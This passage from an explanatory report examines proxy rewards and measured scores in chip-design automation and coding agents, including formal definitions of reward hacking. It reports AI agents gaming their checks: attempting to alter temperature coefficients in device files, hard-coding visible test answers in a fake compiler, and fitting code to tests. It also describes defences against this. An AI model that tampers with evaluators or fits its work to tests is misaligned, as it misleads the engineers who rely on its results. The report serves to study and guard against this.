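| PPAPlace, both | The same predictor | 0.78 | 0.49 |

With both modes, PPAPlace improved WNS by 22 per cent and TNS by 51 per cent over Hier-RTLMP, with no design-rule violations and almost no change in power. Placement with CoOpt took less than a minute, compared with 24 seconds for plain DREAMPlace. The margin over Re2MaP is less certain, because Chen and Han calculated it from published results obtained with a different method for placing the standard cells.

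Three of the five test circuits are close relatives of circuits the predictor was trained on, and on those WNS and TNS improved by 26 and 59 per cent. On the two Ariane circuits, which have no relatives in the training set, WNS and TNS improved by 15 and 38 per cent. Chen and Han chose the weight $\lambda_p$ by trying four values on swerv_wrapper, one of the test circuits. That did little harm, since the average improvements on the other four are 21 and 53 per cent.

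### How a weak predictor can still help

PPAPlace's predictor reached a Kendall's tau of only 0.13 for WNS with labels from before clock tree synthesis. Tau rose to 0.31 with labels from after global routing, and to 0.34 with labels from after detailed routing. A tau of 0.31 means the predictor orders about 66 per cent of pairs correctly, which seems too weak to support a 51 per cent improvement in TNS.

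The figure may understate the predictor's accuracy. On 500 new DREAMPlace layouts of each test circuit, tau averaged 0.58, which means the predictor ordered 79 per cent of pairs correctly. But when Chen and Han trained it on nine of the ten training circuits and tested it on the tenth, tau was between 0.07 and 0.28. Both tests used circuits the predictor had not trained on, so the gap is hard to explain. Anyone adopting the method should measure tau again on their own designs.

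Even the lower figure can be enough, because ranking finished layouts and improving one layout are different tasks. For a small step of length $\epsilon$, the true improvement is

$$\epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the step. Chen and Han estimated $\cos\theta$ by moving components in 100 random directions per circuit and running global routing after each move. It averaged 0.53 for WNS and 0.46 for TNS, and was positive on all five circuits. Each small step along the predicted gradient therefore achieves about half of what a perfect gradient would. A random direction would on average achieve nothing, since a layout has hundreds or thousands of coordinates and nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to the right one. The program can take many such steps for the price of one run of global routing.

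A weak predictor is less useful for picking the best of many finished layouts. Under the bivariate normal model, a tau of 0.31 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. DREAMPlace needs about 6.7 hours to make 1,000 layouts, and choosing among them with this predictor would gain about 1.5 standard deviations of WNS. In the same time, one processor could take about 32 layouts through global routing, and choosing among those would gain about 1.8. A predictor with a tau of 0.58 would gain more than either, about 2.6.

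CoOpt also limits the predictor's influence. Wirelength and density still shape the layout, and the predicted timing only shifts the balance. On swerv_wrapper, raising the predictor's weight $\lambda_p$ from 0.001 to 0.01 improved the WNS ratio from 0.92 to 0.82, but raising it to 0.05 undid most of that gain, bringing the ratio back to 0.90.

Refine's path length is similarly limited, because its predictions become unreliable once the layout moves too far from those in the training data, as happened on swerv_wrapper. Refine returns the layout with the best predicted timing from the whole run, which helps only if the predictions worsen when the true timing does. Running global routing on a few of the saved layouts would be a safer way to choose. Small steps protect against the predictor's errors, but they also limit how much Refine can improve a bad starting layout. On ariane133, Refine improved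 DREAMPlace's WNS ratio from 2.90 to 2.15, still more than twice the baseline, while CoOpt, which can rearrange the whole layout, reached 0.90.

### Fooling a learned predictor

Following the gradient of a neural network is also the standard way to find inputs that fool it. Holtz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors*, tried this on two networks that predict congestion from a layout. They moved 1 per cent of the cells by tiny amounts and kept every cell inside its own global-routing square, so the planned wiring and the true congestion could not change. The predicted congestion score fell by nearly 90 per cent, from 0.010 to 0.0012 for one of the networks. Moving cells at random raised the score slightly, so the drop came from the program's search for moves that lowered the score rather than from a general sensitivity to small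 changes.

Holtz and colleagues searched for failures deliberately, but a gradient-guided placer has everything their search used. A placer that minimises predicted congestion could therefore drift towards the same kind of layout without anyone intending it. This would be exploitation in the same sense as the earlier BlackParrot case, but the cause would be easier to demonstrate because the true congestion provably stays the same while the score collapses.

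Adversarial training, which adds such misleading examples to the training data, gave much better protection. After it, the same attack left the first network's predicted congestion at 0.011. However, the training slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary layouts, and the predicted maps still became less accurate under attack.

Chen and Han do not report a test of this kind on PPAPlace. Refine is partly protected because it keeps only the new macro positions and places the standard cells again, which erases any small cell shifts that might have distorted the prediction. CoOpt moves both macros and cells along the gradient, so it has more ways to exploit the predictor's errors. The post-route results show that such errors did not cancel out CoOpt's gains on the five test circuits, but this might not hold for a longer run or a heavier weight.

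### Learning the reward from expert layouts

Human layouts usually had the best timing in the San Diego comparisons, and chip companies have plenty of them. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, infer a reward from such layouts instead of asking experts to explain their choices. For each of two circuits, ariane133 and superblue1, they collected 50 layouts made with an expert's help and trained a separate reward model on them.

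A finished layout does not record the order in which the expert placed the macros, so the method assumes one. It removes all the macros and puts them back one at a time, which gives a series of partial layouts, each paired with the position the expert chose next. The paper then compares two ways of learning from these pairs:

- EIM-P learns from preferences. For each step, it draws a random legal position and trains the reward model to score the expert's position higher, in the same way that developers train reward models for language models.
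- EIM-D learns from demonstrations. It looks for a reward under which the expert's whole sequence of choices beats the sequences that a policy trained on that reward would produce. A technique called IQ-Learn represents the reward and the policy with a single function, which avoids an unstable contest between two networks.

To test a reward model, Chen and colleagues mixed the expert's position with random legal ones and counted how often the expert's position received the highest reward. The table includes MaskPlace's reward, macro HPWL, for comparison.

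| Circuit | Random model | Macro HPWL | EIM-D | EIM-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 (training) | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| superblue1 (training) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ariane136 (new, similar) | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| superblue18 (new, different) | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

EIM-P looks nearly perfect on the first three circuits. Yet when the team trained a policy on each reward and completed the ariane133 layouts, EIM-P led to slightly worse timing than EIM-D and to 59 design-rule violations, compared with 18. The paper attributes this to overfitting. The test is probably also too easy. It compares an expert's choice with random positions, but the reward has to score the plausible positions that a trained policy proposes, which are much harder to tell from an expert's choice.

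The mismatch was reversed on superblue18. EIM-P's accuracy there was no better than the random model's, but the policy trained on its reward had the best WNS of the five placers tested (−21.8 ns), while the policy trained on EIM-D's reward had the worst (−47.6 ns). A result from one circuit could be luck, but the accuracy score is another proxy, and in these cases it did not reliably show which reward produced the better chip.

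On the seven contest circuits that were new to it, EIM-D had the best average rank of the five placers for routed wirelength, congestion and TNS, but the third best for WNS. It used 9 per cent less wire on average than MaskPlace, which has the same network and training procedure. On the five new OpenROAD circuits, which went through detailed routing, it ranked first on both timing measures.

The learned reward also captures something other than wire length. On ariane133, MaskPlace's routed wires were shorter than the expert's, 7.21 metres against 7.71, but its TNS was 36 per cent worse. EIM-D used more wire than either and came within 11 per cent of the expert's TNS. However, this kind of training does little to push a policy beyond the experts' performance, and the policy can copy habits that suited the example circuit but not a new one.

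### Placers that still report only proxies

Many new RL placers leave the reward unchanged. In *RSPlace*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the policy rotate macros as well as position them, which lowered HPWL by 20 per cent on one circuit compared with the previous best method. They report HPWL and estimated congestion, and list this focus on proxies as a limitation. Their test circuits come from a 2005 contest whose files lack the data needed to calculate timing, so no one can check whether the lower HPWL on those circuits leads to a better chip.

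In *DiversePlace*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same circuits and also train on HPWL, but they warn that RL can over-optimise it. They therefore return a varied set of good layouts for later tools to choose from. During training, a layout earns a bonus for being different only if its HPWL is within a small margin of the best so far. The bonus depends on how far the macros are from their positions in the most similar good layout, with large macros counting for more, and it is capped to stay small relative to the main reward. Without the margin and the cap, a policy could earn the bonus by producing layouts that were different but not good.

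The method kept more varied layouts than competing methods on all eight circuits, and its HPWL was as low as theirs or nearly so. After placing the standard cells, Zhou and colleagues used RUDY, the congestion estimate, to test the benefit of choosing among these layouts. RUDY is a weak check on HPWL because both depend on the same boxes around the nets. Xue and colleagues left it out of their evaluation because they considered it inaccurate and sometimes correlated with HPWL. A much better check is practical on circuits with timing data. Taking 20 candidates through global routing would need about four hours on one processor, or less than half an hour on 16, at Chen and Han's average of 12 minutes per layout.

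## Rewarding the measured result directly: tool tuning and design agents

Even a repaired reward is a proxy, but a team can instead score every attempt by the design tools' final figures. This is too slow for a policy that needs 50,000 trial layouts, but practical when a few dozen attempts are enough or the circuit is small enough for the tools to finish quickly.

### Searching over tool settings

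Synthesis, placement and routing programs have many settings, including on-off switches, choices between methods and numerical thresholds. According to *CROP* (2025), different combinations often lead to drastically different power, performance and area (PPA) on large designs. Engineers have traditionally adjusted the settings by hand. The commercial programs DSO.ai (launched by Synopsys in 2020) and Cerebrus (launched by Cadence in 2021) automate this work, but leave the placement of macros and cells to the existing tools. Each program picks a combination of settings, runs the design tools with it, scores the resulting PPA, and uses the scores so far to pick the next combination.

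Academic tuners use a similar loop. *CAD Tool Design Space Exploration via Bayesian Optimization* (2019) fits a statistical model to the runs so far. Such a model predicts the result of each untried combination and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program next tries a combination with a promising or very uncertain prediction. The tools measure the area, power and delay, and the program updates the model. The model is another learned predictor, but the program uses it only to choose what to try. It chooses which design to keep from the measured results, so a bad prediction wastes a run but cannot make a poor design look good.

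Simple probability helps explain why few runs can be enough. If a program tries $n$ combinations at random, the chance that at least one is among the best fraction $p$ of all combinations is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Trying 59 random tool settings gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in the best 5 per cent, however many possible settings there are. At 3.7 hours per run, this takes 218 hours of computing, or about 15 hours with 16 runs in parallel. The same formula holds for random macro positions, but even the best 5 per cent of those layouts are very poor. The best 5 per cent of tool settings are useful because they adjust programs that already produce competent layouts.

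Data from earlier designs can reduce the number of runs further. *FIST* (2020) points out that companies have usually applied similar settings to previous designs many times, so a tuner can learn which settings matter most. *Machine Learning for Electronic Design Automation* (2021) describes a recommender system that learns from past runs how settings affect results and suggests several combinations for a new circuit.

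Synopsys and Cadence advertise their tuners mainly through customers' results on private designs, so outsiders cannot rerun the comparisons. Even an accurate result can be a poor guide to what another company would gain, because it depends on how good the customer's settings were beforehand and how many runs the engineers had for comparison. A fair baseline would be the best result from trying as many random combinations of settings as the tuner tried.

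Luck also contributes, since small changes to a design's constraints can cause large swings in the result. If power varied randomly between runs along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the best of 50 runs would typically use about 2.25 per cent less power than average, even if the tuner's settings had no effect. The saving would be real, because the company would manufacture that layout, but it would probably disappear once engineers changed the netlist and ran the winning settings again. A buyer should therefore ask for a rerun on a slightly altered netlist.

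Someone still has to decide how much extra power a given gain in speed is worth. That choice is easier with measured results, because a company can estimate the value of a watt or a megahertz, whereas it has no comparable basis for setting AlphaChip's density weight.

### Circuits small enough to measure

RL can also use measured results if the circuit is small. Nvidia's PrefixRL designs arithmetic circuits and is rewarded for meeting timing constraints with as little area and power as possible. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, one of PrefixRL's 64-bit adders takes up 25 per cent less area than the equivalent from industry-standard tools. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, called the circuits "bizarre". An odd structure is less worrying in an adder than in most circuits because everyone agrees on what an adder should output.

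Language models now write and improve circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what a circuit does in each clock cycle. *Alpha-RTL* (2026) trains a model with this reward:

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{syn}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{func}} + 10\,r_{\text{ppa}}, \qquad r_{\text{ppa}} = \frac{A_{\text{ref}}\,D_{\text{ref}}\,P_{\text{ref}}}{A\,D\,P}$$

The first term is for valid code. The second is 1 if the circuit passes the reference testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the circuit and checks its outputs. The third compares the product of area $A$, delay $D$ and power $P$ with that of a reference design. A working copy of the reference earns 11.1, and a version with a fifth less area but the same delay and power earns 13.6.

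With these weights, a circuit that fails the testbench must not receive the PPA term, because a broken circuit 10 per cent smaller than the reference would then earn 11.2, slightly more than a working copy of the reference. The product also rewards a given percentage cut in delay equally whether or not the chip needs the extra speed, much as AlphaChip's proxy cost keeps rewarding lower congestion after a layout is routable.

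*Alpha-RTL* measures area, delay and power after synthesis, before any component has a position. In Chen and Han's study, even timing measured after placement was a poor guide to the final result. But they compared layouts of the same netlist, and rewriting the logic can change the delay much more than moving components does. Early measurements may therefore be more useful for *Alpha-RTL*, though the largest gains still need checking after routing.

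The circuits in these studies are often tiny. *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI accelerator design, reports that the median design in RTLLM, a common test set, has 52 lines of code and 121 cells. *Alpha-RTL* uses RTLLM's successor. ChiPBench's Ariane is more than a thousand times larger than the median RTLLM design. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) reports that one round of PPA feedback can take days or weeks for larger designs.

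*Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) treats each design as a point in a space with separate axes for power, performance and area, instead of combining them into one fixed sum. A new design's reward is the volume of points that it, but no earlier design, beats on every measure. A large, fast circuit and a small, slow one can both earn a reward, and an engineer can choose between them later. The method still relies on a testbench to check correctness.

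### OpenAI's changes to working circuits

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes circuit changes that its language models made for Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip for running AI models, and for AMD processors. The figures in the table come from *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

| Circuit | Reported change |
|---|---|
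| A Jalapeño multiplier | About 15% less cell area after synthesis; result ready in one clock cycle instead of two |
| A Jalapeño adder | About 15% less cell area; still two cycles |
| Jalapeño's vector unit | About 13% less cell area (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Jalapeño's matrix unit | About 10% less cell area (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Key blocks of AMD's flagship GPU | Up to 14% better PPA |
| Key blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU | Single-digit percentage improvement in PPA |

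Area after synthesis is a direct count of the cells, but later steps change the cell area, so the saving on the finished layout could be larger or smaller. OpenAI says that tests of the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that the new circuits work, but measuring the area saved would require comparing finished layouts of the old and new circuits.

The chip's overall performance does not isolate the effect either. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the comparison systems at peak throughput, but that advantage also reflects the chip's memory, network and software.

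The AMD work began from blocks that engineers had already heavily optimised. OpenAI says its models achieved in under five months what would normally take about a year. "Up to 14 per cent" is the best result, not the average, and a single PPA percentage does not show how much of the gain was in power, speed or area. AMD's use of the changes is better evidence because it shows that experienced engineers found the results good enough to build, as Google's use of AlphaChip did. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and added others to its production files for later versions.

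The models also used Synopsys tools to check that each change preserved the circuit's function. Some such tools can prove that two circuits give the same output for every possible input, which no practical testbench can do. The old circuit then serves as a complete specification. A change such as the faster multiplier is harder to check, because its answers arrive a cycle earlier and the surrounding circuit has to handle the new timing.

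OpenAI also tested five models on two open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and ibex, in 9,881 scored runs. One task was to raise the throughput of an existing core, and the other was to write a core from a text specification. All five models scored higher for both cores when writing from a specification. OpenAI cautions that the new cores could omit features such as performance counters or some additional instructions, so a higher score did not necessarily mean a better product. It plans to add stricter functional requirements, a limit on area and a timing check after physical synthesis.

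A model can make this kind of omission without intending to cheat. If no test reads the performance counters, removing them simplifies the design without lowering the score. A model that improves an existing circuit has fewer opportunities to leave things out, provided the check compares the new version with the whole of the old one.

### Agents that start from a specification

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on the whole path from specification to physical layout, using 24 digital and 9 analog tasks. For a digital circuit, the agent chooses the architecture and how to run the design flow. For an analog circuit, which works with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros, it chooses the arrangement and sizes of the devices. Independent evaluators then run functional tests and physical checks. They measure the timing and power of digital circuits after layout, and simulate analog circuits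 with the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the wires.

Across 396 runs of six agents, 25.0 per cent of the final digital submissions and 35.2 per cent of the analog ones qualified. These rates correspond to 72 of 288 digital runs and 38 of 108 analog runs if each agent attempted every task twice, which fits the totals. Successful runs often improved their designs substantially. In failed runs, agents had trouble accounting for how decisions at one stage affected later ones, lost designs that had already worked, and failed to repair faults that the checks had identified. The program that runs the agent could prevent some of these failures by saving every design that passes and submitting the best.

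Wong also introduces a measure of efficiency, Optimization Trajectory Quality. It averages the best verified quality so far over the computing work used, then reduces that average according to how many of the agent's saved designs failed the checks. Suppose an agent has no valid design for the first quarter of its work, then reaches a quality of 0.8 and never improves on it. The average is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If half of its saved designs failed and the reduction is proportional, the score is 0.3. The measure suits a user who wants steady progress, but ranking agents by the quality they deliver is better for a user who cares only about the final chip, because the reduction penalises failed experiments even when they lead to a better design.

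Success rates vary widely with the task. The best agent scored only 16.6 per cent on a chip-design benchmark from Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) tested 15 combinations of model and software on 50 tasks that require a circuit diagram but no layout. The combinations passed between 8 and 78 per cent of their attempts.

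A dependable check makes an unreliable agent more useful. In the analog benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 68 per cent of its attempts but solved 96 per cent of the tasks at least once in three tries, and an engineer could have kept the successful circuits. However, repeated attempts are also more likely to exploit a gap in the check. If each attempt independently had a 2 per cent chance of passing through a loophole, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 50 attempts did so.

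### What a measured score leaves out

*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) addresses the worry that language models are too unreliable for chip design by having the model propose designs and conventional tools decide whether they pass. The final judgement therefore doesn't depend on the model's guesses about timing or power. But the tools check only what engineers ask them to check, so the specification problem shifts from whether the score is accurate to whether it covers everything that matters.

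The largest gap is in testing functional correctness. A multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and a testbench with a million of them covers about one in 18 trillion. Ordinary mistakes usually affect many inputs, so a random test catches them, but a circuit fitted to the test can be wrong on every other input. Zang and colleagues also warn that high pass rates on small modules can be misleading, because much of the difficulty in designing a real chip is getting the modules to work together.

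Timing results depend on constraints that somebody wrote. Relaxing the clock can remove a violation without improving the circuit. Engineers can also tell the timing tool to ignore a path that the chip never uses in practice. If an agent can do the same to a late path that the chip does use, WNS can improve without the chip getting any faster. Power figures likewise depend on assumptions about how often signals switch. Who may edit these constraints and assumptions will matter more as agents run the tools themselves. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two companies plan to build a model for that purpose.

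A chip also has to work when it is hot or cold, when its supply voltage dips, and when its transistors come out slightly faster or slower than intended. An optimiser that measures a circuit under only one of these conditions can improve that result by reducing the safety margin in the others. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* therefore applies between 11 and 2,083 electrical checks to each circuit, many of which repeat the same measurement under different conditions.

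Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* that design-rule checking involves thousands of rules, many of them negotiable with customers. A fixed checker cannot identify which violations a customer would accept in exchange for a better chip.

### Evidence of gaming

The clearest documented case comes from the development of *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*. Reviewers looking for weaknesses found reward hacking, including attempts to alter the temperature coefficients in the process design kit, the manufacturer's files that describe how its devices behave. These coefficients set how much a device's properties change as it warms up. Setting them to zero, for example, could make a circuit that drifts with temperature look stable in simulation, although the manufactured chip would still drift. The paper's account of the incident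 omits the number of attempts and the models involved.

The benchmark's designers then moved the final tests to an isolated environment with its own copy of the files, and allowed only the submitted circuit into it. Agents still know every requirement but cannot see how the tests implement it. In the main experiment, the verifier rejected 24 of 2,250 submissions as illegal, and another 1,364 were legal but failed the electrical requirements. The 24 rejections don't measure how often agents cheated, because an illegal circuit can be an honest mistake and a successful trick would be counted as a pass.

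A less obvious form of gaming is fitting a circuit to the tests. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* calls this "over-solving" and warns that an agent with full access to test feedback may tailor its code to the observed failures instead of implementing the intended behaviour. It adds that existing benchmarks for RTL agents generally cannot detect it. Reliable figures on how often models game hardware-design checks are therefore lacking, although software tasks provide more evidence.

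By contrast, *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which covers photonic circuits and other physical devices, included two task variants that openly encouraged agents to attack the evaluator, and in the completed runs the agents declined or stopped without trying. This is reassuring about explicit invitations, but two variants are a small test. The experiment also does not address a model that finds a shortcut while trying to meet a difficult specification, or one whose training has rewarded such shortcuts.

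Some benchmarks now include defences that a company could copy. The simplest is to remeasure the finished design rather than rely on the agent's own results. *ICLayout-Bench* (2026) freezes each submitted layout, and an independent evaluator reruns the physical and functional checks before scoring it. *AIChipBench* combines public tests with held-out ones and checks that protected files are unchanged. Held-out tests stay useful only while their results are kept out of the reward, because an optimiser scored on them can fit them too.

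The checker also needs testing. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), which tests agents on a commercial 65 nm process, first ran its verifier on correct reference designs, empty submissions and designs with deliberate faults. A company could test a measured score the same way before training or tuning against it, for example by deliberately relaxing the clock, removing a feature or altering a device model and checking whether the score goes up.

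## Specifying rewards in other domains: what carries over from chips and what does not

An engineer who doubts a placement score can run the layout through the full design flow and compare the score with the result. Developers of coding agents and chatbots also train on proxies, but people must judge the final results, and sometimes even they cannot do so reliably. Two formal definitions of reward hacking help separate the lessons that apply generally from those specific to chip placement.

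### When a better score can never mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy, whatever route the optimiser takes. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, has

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

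where $J$ is the average total reward a policy earns. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot always follows a fixed plan. The kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room, so ignoring it can make two plans tie but cannot reverse their ranking.

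That safety disappears once the robot can choose its plan at random. Cleaning the whole house earns 3 true points and 2 proxy points, so a robot that does this one time in six and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 true points and 0.33 proxy points. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 1 true point and 0 proxy points, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. The same happens for any probability of cleaning the whole house between zero and one in three.

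The same construction works whenever a policy's position on the proxy's scale differs from its position on the true reward's scale. It fails only if the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues prove this both for the set of all policies and for the subset that score close to the best on the proxy. For a finite list of policies, they prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

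A chip divided into a grid has a finite number of layouts, so the theorem does not rule out a safe proxy for placement. But a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of layouts in the opposite order from the true objective, and every proxy measured so far does this for some pairs, even timing after global routing. The definition therefore does not distinguish an excellent proxy from a useless one.

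Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They advise treating a learned reward as a way of producing a policy, and validating that policy before using it. Chip engineers already do this when they check AlphaChip's layouts with the full tools.

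### Hacking relative to a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, which excludes scores that nobody would have chosen. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

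In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed means shorter commutes. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely but left the cars on the ramps stuck indefinitely.

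The table gives the true reward in four settings; higher is better. The last column shows results from training with a penalty for deviating from the base policy.

| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
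| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The penalty, at the best strength tried, prevented hacking in all four. Finding that strength requires measuring the true reward, which a chip company could do on a few layouts.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If $r$ is the correlation under the base policy, $\Delta$ an improvement over that policy, and $\sigma$ a standard deviation under it, then

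$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term $\chi^2$ grows as the new policy spends more time in situations that are rare under the base policy. For the simplest kind of optimisation, choosing the best of $n$ layouts by proxy score, it works out at $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula gives the correlation needed to guarantee that the choice is on average no worse than a random layout:

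| Layouts to choose from | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

AlphaChip's proxy cost has an estimated correlation of 0.59 with routed wirelength, which is high enough for choosing among five layouts but not ten. Its correlation of 0.14 with TNS is too low even for choosing between two. Timing after global routing would be good enough for choosing among 30. These are worst-case requirements, and under the bivariate normal model any positive correlation helps on average. But the table shows why a correlation that looks respectable before training is weak evidence of how a proxy will perform after heavy optimisation.

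The penalty has to apply to the situations a policy reaches, because limiting each decision may not be enough. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Small differences can also accumulate in placement. If a policy had an independent 99 per cent chance of matching a reference placer on each of Ariane's 133 macros, it would reproduce the whole layout only 26 per cent of the time.

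Whether the chip cases count as reward hacking under this definition depends on the base policy. If the base policy is random placement, the proxy cost probably correlates with timing, because very bad layouts score worse than passable ones. But AlphaChip and annealing almost certainly beat random placement, so neither would be hacking. If the base policy is a human expert, AlphaChip meets the condition about outcomes, since its TNS was worse in all nine San Diego cases. Nobody knows whether it meets the condition about correlation, because the study has only one human layout per case.

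Both conditions have been roughly measured for OpenROAD's macro placer. HPWL had almost no correlation with WNS across its layouts, and DREAMPlace, which minimises wirelength and density, produced worse average timing. Optimisation led to a worse result, but this case falls outside the definition because HPWL was a bad proxy for timing from the start. Chen and Han's run on swerv_wrapper also falls outside it. Their predictor tracked timing well at first and then failed, but the layout never became worse than the one they started from.

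The most useful base policy is whatever the user would otherwise rely on, which for a chip company is usually a commercial placer or its own engineers. The company could test AlphaChip against this base policy on one circuit by making 30 layouts with the commercial tool, measuring how well proxy cost correlates with timing across them, and comparing their average result with AlphaChip's.

### Coding agents that learn from tests

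According to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), developers train coding agents on tasks from real software projects and reward them for passing automated tests. Project maintainers apply a broader standard when they decide whether to merge a change. They want code that works, that others can read, and that does not disturb unrelated features.

Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, tried to measure this standard directly in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). Maintainers from 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and defined what they would require before merging a solution. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 per cent on all the tasks, 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. Newer models may do much better.

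In one task, an agent had to route all warnings through a new function. Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so it would pass a test, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The maintainers treated this as grounds for rejection. Another reviewer might have merged the code and asked for a correction, which shows how much this reference result depends on judgement. Lu and colleagues also cite experiments by the evaluator METR, in which high-scoring models often produced changes that maintainers would not accept.

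Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of coding tasks on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated review, which a researcher then checked, classed 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, while a panel of engineers counted 249. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Others were so lax that incomplete fixes passed.

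Even by the lower count, only 72.6 per cent of the tasks were sound, so a model that passed 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7 per cent of the set. Some of those passes may reflect correct code, since a lax test accepts good code as well as bad. But they cannot all count as evidence of skill, and training on a similar set of tasks would give rewards for the wrong reasons.

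### Passing the parts and failing the whole

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far a test score can drift from the program a user wanted. They gave agents 30 large tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure is

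$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

Every model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two grew with the size of the program. Among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. Among those with more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning that an agent passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks also had sizable gaps.

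Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent did game the visible tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored their answers. But a program written without any gaming would also produce a gap if its parts were connected incorrectly. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of skill explains much of the gap. In the terms used earlier for chips, the visible tests may often be uninformative about the whole program even when the agent isn't exploiting them.

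The study also tracked the gap during each run, much as an engineer can save layouts at intervals and route them. More attempts did not reliably close the gap, and for the agents Codex and Claude Code it clearly widened in the later steps. If the visible score had already reached its maximum, the widening means that further work made the program worse. As with HPWL and timing, a score that adds up local successes can miss the few interactions that determine whether the whole design works.

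### How often agents game their tests

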